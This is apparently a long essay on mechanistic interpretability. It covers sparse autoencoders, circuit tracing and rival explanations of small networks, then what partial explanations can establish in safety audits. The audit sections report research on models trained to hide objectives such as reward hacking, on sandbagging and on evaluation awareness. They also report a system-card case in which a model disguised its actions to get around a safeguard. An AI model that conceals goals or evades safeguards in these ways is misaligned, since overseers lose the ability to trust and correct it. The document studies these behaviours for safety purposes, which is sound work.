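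Within a graph, researchers can measure how much influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be followed all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node. A more lenient measure, completeness, gives credit for partly explained steps, and on this the same graph scored 80%. Both scores are for the full graph, which no one could read. On another prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what happens when the graph is cut down to a readable size:

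| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Their usual setting gives the graph with 55 nodes. The table puts numbers on the conflict between faithful and comprehensible explanations.

Anthropic's researchers applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and judged that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those, the graphs the method produced explained only part of what the model did. The other three quarters of the prompts matter more for anyone who hopes for a complete explanation, and some of those failures have known causes.

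### Influences that do not appear in the graph

Many failures involve attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the model does this because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it picked that word out of all the earlier ones. It picked "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Researchers had understood this mechanism in small models years before, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is a step backwards here.

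The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at most of the mechanism.

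Graphs also omit inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Claude has features that lead it to say it cannot answer a question, and recognising a well-known name suppresses them. To explain why Claude made up an answer about a person, an investigator needs to know why these features were off. Researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. Without a comparison like this, an investigator would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

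Sometimes most of the nodes are error nodes. In one test, a user asked Claude to write malicious software and disguised the request with odd capitals and scrambled spelling. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. People who want to misuse a model are especially likely to write such prompts, so the method may work worst on the prompts for which an explanation would be most useful.

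A graph without error nodes could still be wrong, because the transcoder learns to produce the same numbers as the model but may compute them differently. For example, transcoders trained separately for each layer suggested that features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. The transcoder that spans all the layers merges such repeated steps, so if the model does work this way, the simpler graph does not show it.

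Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by disturbing the original model and the replacement in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but differed greatly after several more layers. The arrows between features were a better rough guide. Their strengths had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about the model, but those hypotheses still need to be tested on the model itself.

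### What the unexplained remainder consists of

The error of a sparse autoencoder could be random noise that the model does not use, features that a larger dictionary would include, or something that no short list of features can express. A complete explanation could ignore the noise, and larger dictionaries would capture more of the missing features, but the third kind of error would require a different method.

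If the error were pure noise, it would be impossible to predict from the rest of the model's activity. Engels and colleagues tried to predict it using only weighted sums of the numbers in x. They fitted the weights on 150,000 examples and tested them on another 97,000. In a typical case, the weighted sums predicted about half of the error and over 90% of its size. The share of the error itself that they predicted ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders, but the error was far too predictable to be pure noise. Large autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

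The predictable part probably includes many undiscovered features. A feature is a fixed pattern, so a weighted sum can measure how strongly it is present even if the dictionary lacks it. The predictable part shrank when the dictionary grew, as we would expect if it included such features.

The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionary grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features per token did not change. In some other layers it shrank somewhat, though there were too few autoencoders to be sure. To look for features in it, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest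 that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features, though it may still contain some.

Using the existing dictionary better did not help much either. A slower but more careful way of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3% to 5%, but barely reduced the unpredictable part. Features from earlier in the model did predict 4% to 14% of that part.

When Engels and colleagues added the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error back to the reconstruction, each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. So the model appears to use the unpredictable part too, whatever it consists of.

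The omitted part shrank when the autoencoder was allowed more active features per token. So some of what seems inexpressible may just need more than about 60 features. If so, it was left out because the description was too short, not because anything in the model is inscrutable.

### Whether the remainder keeps shrinking

Leo Gao's 2024 study of autoencoders at OpenAI found that the error fell with the size of the dictionary according to a formula of this kind:

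error = c + a / Nᵇ

N is the number of features, and a, b and c are constants. The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, leaving c as the minimum. In the formula that fitted best, c was above zero, so no number of features would bring the total to zero.

It can be hard to tell from a few measurements whether the error has a floor. Suppose dictionaries of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million features left errors of 30%, 20% and 15%. These numbers exactly fit a floor of 10%, with the remaining error halving with each tenfold increase in features. If the error instead fell by a third with each increase and had no floor, the three values would be 30%, 20% and 13.3%, which is not very different. But at a billion features, the error would be 10.6% with the floor and about 4% without it.

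If the error kept falling towards zero, that would support those who expect to recover a network's mechanisms in full. If it levelled off regardless of the method used, that would favour those who think every understandable explanation of a large model leaves something out. So far, the error seems to level off when researchers only enlarge the dictionary, but changes of method have reduced it further. In the graph where 61% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt, only 37% could be traced using transcoders trained separately for each layer, with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues say that moving away from these per-layer transcoders brought their biggest improvement, while adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

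However, a smaller error does not guarantee a better explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, built artificial activity from known features and checked whether autoencoders could find them. Three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real models may be easier or harder than this artificial case, but it shows that an autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation with features that are mostly wrong. When that happens, the explained part needs as much scrutiny as the unexplained part.

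Barez and colleagues describe one way that a label that looks right can give the wrong idea of when a feature is active. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short", because the dictionary also has a feature for that word, which activates instead. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more specialised features, which can make this problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during", using twelve prompts that the model completes with that word. No single feature was active on all twelve, and the features were less general in larger transcoders.

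### Competition from simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not been trained on. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and it takes very little computation to train. The probes did better. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

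Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. In every condition they tried, detectors built from autoencoder features did worse on average than a standard probe. Autoencoders had also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did those jobs about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods, but early successes repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with. They also warn that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, because newer designs that reconstructed activity better did not do correspondingly better on the study's tasks.

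One critic replied that the Google DeepMind experiment had tested whether a detector generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that might be false even if autoencoders found exactly the right features. The critic also thought that researchers had chosen applications where there was little reason to expect interpretability to help.

This reply has some merit, because a probe needs labelled examples of something the investigator already has in mind, whereas an autoencoder can find a feature that nobody was looking for. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend more direct methods when the concept is known in advance. A probe also explains very little. It can show that information about harmful intent is present in the model's activity, but not how the model computed that information or how it uses it.

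The negative results therefore count more against the usefulness of autoencoders than against the possibility of explaining a model. They do bear on coverage, because a probe reads all of the activity, including the part that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and some of the information the probe needs may be in that part.

Google DeepMind continued to develop these tools and in December 2025 released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders and transcoders for every model in its Gemma 3 family, the largest of which has 27 billion weights (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company suggests using them to study, among other things, differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

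### What automation has made cheaper

Collections like this spare other researchers the expense of training their own dictionaries. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) similarly released tools for producing the graphs, which Anthropic describes as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then repeated and extended the work together, according to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore the graphs.

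Language models now also do most of the labelling, because no team of people could describe 30 million features. A model reads some of the texts that activate a feature and proposes a label. Researchers can check the label by having a model use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Engels and colleagues, for example, used a model with 70 billion weights to label 1,000 features from each of their two new autoencoders and test the labels.

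The labels are less reliable than they look. Ameisen and colleagues could check every addition feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on examples. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because an answer ending in 5 so often came next, but it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". A language model that labels features from the same kind of examples could easily make such mistakes too. For a feature connected with refusing requests, no one can check the label this way, because the possible requests can't all be listed.

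People still have to combine the features into an explanation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces circuits in a Gemma model that handles both pictures and text. Software produces the graph for each prompt, but human experts derive the final circuit from it. Automation has therefore not yet removed the most laborious part of producing a complete explanation.

AI agents could in principle take over this stage too. A 2026 experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues discuss, gives some reason to doubt the present tools. Agents had to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Those that could use tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that had only transcripts of what it had written.

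## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Even if better tools reproduced everything a model computes, researchers could still disagree about how it works. If several incompatible explanations pass every test of faithfulness, there may be no single full explanation. This problem arises even in networks with fewer than ten units.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. An explanation had to include the logical steps that lead to the answer, such as "both inputs are on", and the parts of the network that carry them out.

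One way to look for an explanation is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to assign each unit a logical step that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Another way to explain a network is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms for XOR and found that both matched perfectly, in 159 different ways.

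Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell when a network learned up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they could be less ambiguous than their size suggests, but nobody can search them exhaustively to check.

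### What the explanations disagree about

These counts overstate how much the interpretations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network. In half of them, one unit detects that the inputs are not both on, and in the other half it detects that neither is on. The unit's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on and lowest when both are. Describing the unit as a yes-or-no step means dividing this scale somewhere, and either division works. Both interpretations fit the description that the unit counts the inputs that are off.

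Other interpretations differ only about situations that no normal input produces. In the XOR network whose unit A counts the inputs, A is active if at least one input is on, and B is active if both are. The output unit might compute "A and not B" or "exactly one of A and B". These differ only when B is active and A is not, which no on/off input can cause. But an investigator can create this state by holding A at 0 and B at 1. The output is then 0, so "exactly one of A and B" is wrong.

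Some disagreements are about where in the network information is located. In the network with the 24 interpretations, two units both carry the information that at least one input is on, so an explanation can point to either. An explanation that covered both units and how the rest of the network uses them would remove this disagreement.

Many of the 85 circuits also leave out units that are active in the real network. A circuit's ability to do the task alone does not show that the network relies only on that circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simple explanations would be enough to identify the right one, because it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for involving one more unit. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. A complete explanation would have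 to do this anyway, so their result is more of a problem for people who find one working circuit and call it *the* circuit.

### Matching a network's states to an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues tested algorithms with a method based on causal abstraction. An investigator matches each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, then checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the step.

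Suppose the proposed algorithm for the counting network works out whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and answers yes if at least one is on but not both. The investigator matches "at least one" to unit A and "both" to unit B, and tests B as follows:

1. Run the network with both inputs on and record B's activation, which is 1.
2. Run it again with only one input on, but replace B's usual 0 with the recorded 1.
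3. Make the same change in the algorithm. It now has "both" set to yes, so it answers no.
4. Compare the outputs. The network computes (1 × 1) + (−2 × 1) = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so it also answers no.

The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. In this example it is 100%.

In larger networks, a step may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore translate a layer's activations into a new list of equally many numbers, make the swap there and translate back. They usually allow only linear translations, in which every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible translation. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, with perfect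 accuracy, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as all texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

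The proof works because each input produces different activations in every layer. An unrestricted translation can identify the input from these activations, carry out the algorithm's step and store the result in one of the new numbers. When the investigator swaps that number, the translation back can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The translation itself therefore carries out the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network does the task.

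The assumption that different inputs produce different activations fails in the counting network. When only one input is on, the hidden layer does not record which one, so no translation could recover the step "the first input is on" from that layer. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinct before training, and they think this roughly holds in practice.

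They also tried this on the Pythia language models, using versions with up to 410 million weights. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate step was to check whether the giver was the person named first. With a flexible non-linear translation, this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which could not do the task. In these cases, the match did not require the assumption that the network does the task.

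### Restricting the match and testing it on new cases

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem about physical objects decades ago. If physical states can be paired with computational states in any way, almost anything computes almost everything. Searle suggested that, by that standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor. One reply is to restrict the pairings, which for networks usually means allowing only linear translations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues used, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only after full training.

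This restriction to linear translations is reasonable if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a step of this kind non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, which investigators would miss if they allowed only linear translations.

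Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that link causally unrelated parts of a model in a way that imitates the step an investigator is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, the most restricted translations in that study, failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks, but more flexible linear translations made false discoveries more likely. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear match was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that the translation had learned part of the task.

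Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear translation on names absent from its training data, it did badly, as expected if it had mostly memorised the names. Yet their translations did work on new examples that resembled the old ones, so a new test is useful only if its examples differ from the training examples in a way that would expose memorisation. The explanation of how a sparse model closes brackets did better, since it predicted a mistake that nobody had seen the model make.

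### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders do not require investigators to propose an algorithm in advance, but the features they find depend on how many the investigator allows, so these may not be the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model.

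Researchers added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some features reduced the reconstruction error because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. Others increased it because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained. Some of these repeated features were more specific versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary, while others combined several.

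Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a single feature for "blue square". Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the second because it needs only one active feature. They also trained another autoencoder to break down the features of a large dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

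So there may be no answer to whether GPT-2 has a single feature for Einstein, any more than to whether a blue square is one thing or two. This is harmless as long as researchers can translate between the descriptions that different dictionaries give. Small dictionaries also miss some information, which is a more serious problem because it makes their descriptions incomplete. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

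### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model then labelled a sample of the autoencoders' features and scored how well each label predicted where its feature was active.

The features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained networks in the larger models, but lower in the smallest. In a control, a trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated, and the scores fell to about the level of chance.

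The control suggests that the readable features came from patterns in the text. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The feature's label may accurately describe the pattern even though the network has learned nothing.

A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of words, as abstract features should, while in random models they remained tied to one or a few words. The readability result therefore does not show that features in trained models are illusory. But a high readability score is weak evidence of what a model has learned unless the same method gives a random network a lower score.

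### Rival circuits in language models

The features and circuits that researchers report for real language models also vary with their methods. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), one widely used method for finding circuits gives markedly different results when researchers paraphrase the prompts. The evidence conflicts on whether such differing circuits describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights looked different for different inputs, but could replace one another without changing the function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained through different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable. If the latter finding holds more widely, two competent investigators could examine the same model and reach substantively different conclusions.

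*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large model contains so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same output. The small differences between their outputs do not change the model's preferred answer if it is far enough ahead of the others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in three families of language models and found alternative circuits more often when the model was unsure. The proof might suggest the opposite, but it shows only that alternatives can exist and does not establish how often researchers will find them.

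### Networks that really use different algorithms

Two explanations can also differ because they describe different networks. Zhong and colleagues showed this for addition with remainders in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The network Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered uses a method called Clock. Networks with a similar structure, such as the one Yip and colleagues explained, often use a method called Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates.

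The two methods can be told apart by their output scores. For numbers a and b on a circle with 59 positions, the correct answer scores 1 under Clock, but under Pizza it scores

|cos(k(a − b)/2)|

where k is the angle between neighbouring numbers, about 6.1 degrees if they are one step apart. For 10 + 11, this is 0.999. For 10 + 39, whose points are almost opposite each other, it is only 0.03, so the network needs other circles to find the answer. An investigator who checks how the scores depend on the distance between a and b can therefore find out which method a network uses.

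Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength and found that the networks switched abruptly between the methods. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. There is therefore no single explanation of how networks in general add, although there may be one for how a particular network does.

Even networks with the same design can solve the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the running answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that language models with about a billion weights also have the same abilities but use different mechanisms. It compares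 them to vertebrates, octopuses and insects, which can all see but use different families of proteins.

### One network described at several levels

Whether two algorithms count as different can depend on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial clues. In one Pizza network, a group of units responds to numbers about four apart. This narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other spacings narrow it further. The units of Clock and Pizza networks look almost identical once the numbers are in a suitable order.

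This does not refute Zhong and colleagues, because the two methods still give different scores to 10 + 39. To predict those scores, an engineer needs to know which method the network uses, but the more abstract account can explain why the network needs several circles. Similarly, if one doctor attributes a faint to low blood pressure and another to standing up too fast, people accept both as explanations at different levels.

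Differences in level do not account for all the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, since they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. Some of those rivals predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, so a further experiment could decide between them. Others might make the same predictions for every input and intervention, in which case no experiment could. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever version makes a problem easier, and still regard the orbits of the planets as explained.

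## What incomplete explanations can show about safety

An auditor who checks an AI model before its release has to consider what an explanation leaves out, because the unexplained part of the model might cause harm. Physicists, by contrast, can leave the choice between two equivalent theories open because no prediction depends on it.

An auditor looking for a harmful mechanism, such as one that makes the model write insecure code for certain users, can find it with a partial explanation that happens to include it. Showing that the model has no such mechanism seems to require an explanation of everything the model does.

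### What an audit that explains 95% would establish

Suppose the features in an audit reproduce 95% of the variation in a model's activity over a large collection of texts, and none of these features looks harmful. The 95% measures how much of that variation the features reproduce, not the chance that the model hides nothing.

However, the percentage is an average over texts, and a dangerous mechanism may rarely be active. Suppose a mechanism responds only to a password that appears in one text in a million, and accounts for all of the model's activity on that text. It would contribute about 0.0001% of the total activity, so the unexplained 5% could include 50,000 such mechanisms. A small share of the activity can also have a large effect, as the J-space does.

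The chance that a model still has a harmful mechanism after passing an audit depends on how likely the mechanism was before the audit and how often the audit would have found it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a harmful mechanism, and the audit finds 60% of these and never raises a false alarm. Then 40 of the 940 models that pass are harmful, or about 4%. If the audit finds only 20%, then 80 of the 980 models that pass are harmful, or about 8%. This calculation does not use the 95% figure for explained activity. Explaining more of the activity presumably raises the detection rate, but nobody knows by how much. The unexplained parts may also be the ones that matter most for safety, as they were when circuit tracing failed on a disguised request for malicious software.

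An incomplete explanation can still rule out harm if it shows that the unexplained part can have only a limited effect. If the explained factors put a loan applicant 10 points above the threshold and the unexplained factors can't subtract more than 3, the bank knows the unexplained factors won't reverse the decision, whatever they are. But researchers have no useful limits of this kind for large language models, and good ones were hard to find even for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

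### Searching for an objective that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds only if they know the right answer, so they plant a harmful tendency in a model and ask others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have reward hacking as its objective and to conceal this. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing what the developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

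The exercise introduced a technique in which the investigator has a chatbot write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The chatbot may have learned to withhold information when it writes as the assistant, but the message it writes as the user can reveal what it was trained on. The technique doesn't involve looking inside the model.

Four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. In another exercise from 2025, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Their failure doesn't show that access to the models' internals would have been enough.

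Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent in place of human teams, so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They varied the training to produce 56 models. The agent could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged any of them correct.

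| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The model has to begin its reply with given words | 51.6% |
| Researchers strengthen a pattern for honesty in the model's activity | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat. None of these three tools reads or changes the model's internal activity, and the tools that do were less successful overall. The honesty pattern, for instance, made models report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

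Looking inside the model did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance that prompted the agent to ask about the subject. But with two of the text-based tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

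The results also show that investigators can miss a mechanism even when their explanation includes it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made better use of those features.

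The best tool's success rate of 58% is close to the 60% in the calculation above. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were later penalised in training for confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles a future system that hides something.

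Neither rate is enough to show that a real model is harmless. Every model in the study had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this and always made ten guesses. The study therefore doesn't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model, or when it should conclude that there is nothing to find. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small and fairly interpretable part of a model.

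### Audits of models before their release

Anthropic has used partial explanations in audits of its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity at a single token in words, and a second, shortened copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activity.

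This was enough to find a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. These examples confirmed the diagnosis, so the researchers did not have to rely on the descriptions alone.

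The tool also revealed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, but the descriptions of its activity included "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that signs of such awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model hardly ever said it was being tested.

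We can't directly check what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the signs appeared where one would expect them. They were more common in evaluations than in real use, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. This pattern is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something real. It also makes the model's good behaviour in tests less reassuring, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

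The descriptions are much weaker evidence that something is absent. They sometimes contain made-up details, such as a king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty, although the general theme is usually right. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activity, so omitting a rare mechanism that contributes almost nothing to the total loses little reward.

AI agents with this tool also investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. They found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools did, and could do so without seeing the training data, which earlier automated auditors had needed. This is an advance for outside auditors, who may not have the data. But Marks and colleagues had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents about it, a method they introduced, and AuditBench found models trained this way the easiest to audit.

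Companies describe their audits in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, says the company was concerned enough about the model's abilities to hold a 24-hour alignment review before using an early version widely internally. It had never done this before. *Section 4a*, an outside reader's summary of the card, mentions interpretability staff among the reviewers. The model passed, and Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February.

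Interpretability helped Anthropic judge what Claude Mythos Preview was doing when it misbehaved. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an early version that tried to start a program with extra permissions. When a safeguard blocked it, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising its actions. In this and similar episodes, features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. In June, Anthropic reported similar evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions broke the rules. Such findings make it harder to dismiss an action as a misunderstanding.

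However, they were not the stated reason for the main decisions. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In September, Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

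Anthropic also did not claim to have ruled out hidden problems. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but listed problems with its own safety process, including a risk that it had overestimated the reliability of monitoring models' written reasoning. It wrote that it was "not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines".

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

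Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability will probably never justify such confidence in a superintelligent system. He was responding to Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability and to a view he had once held. According to that view, researchers have to look inside AI systems because a deceptive one can say whatever people want to hear but will find it much harder to fake its internal processing.

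Nanda objected that this argument applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers seldom have a known right answer to check them against. Failing to find a mechanism for deception is weak evidence that none exists. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" he asked, and wondered whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubted that either approach would achieve this against superintelligence without a breakthrough. He was not very sure of this forecast, because he couldn't predict what vast numbers of AI researchers might discover.

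He still considers interpretability worthwhile as one of several checks, because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an interpretability check misses 50%. If the failures are independent, only 10% of deceptive models pass both, so even a poor second check halves the misses. But if the interpretability check misses every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, 20% still get through.

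It therefore matters how independent the checks are. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the AI evaluators in that audit came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The tool that describes activity in words may have a similar weakness, because it starts out as copies of the model it describes.

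People who want interpretability to provide assurance have reason to ask for more than another imperfect check. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. That would include jailbreaks nobody has found yet. He also pointed out that companies avoid using AI in some settings, such as high-stakes finance, because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. An imperfect check would still leave them unable to fully set those limits.

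A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed a way around the difficulty of proving that nothing is hidden in a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. They would then need to check only the part they had kept.

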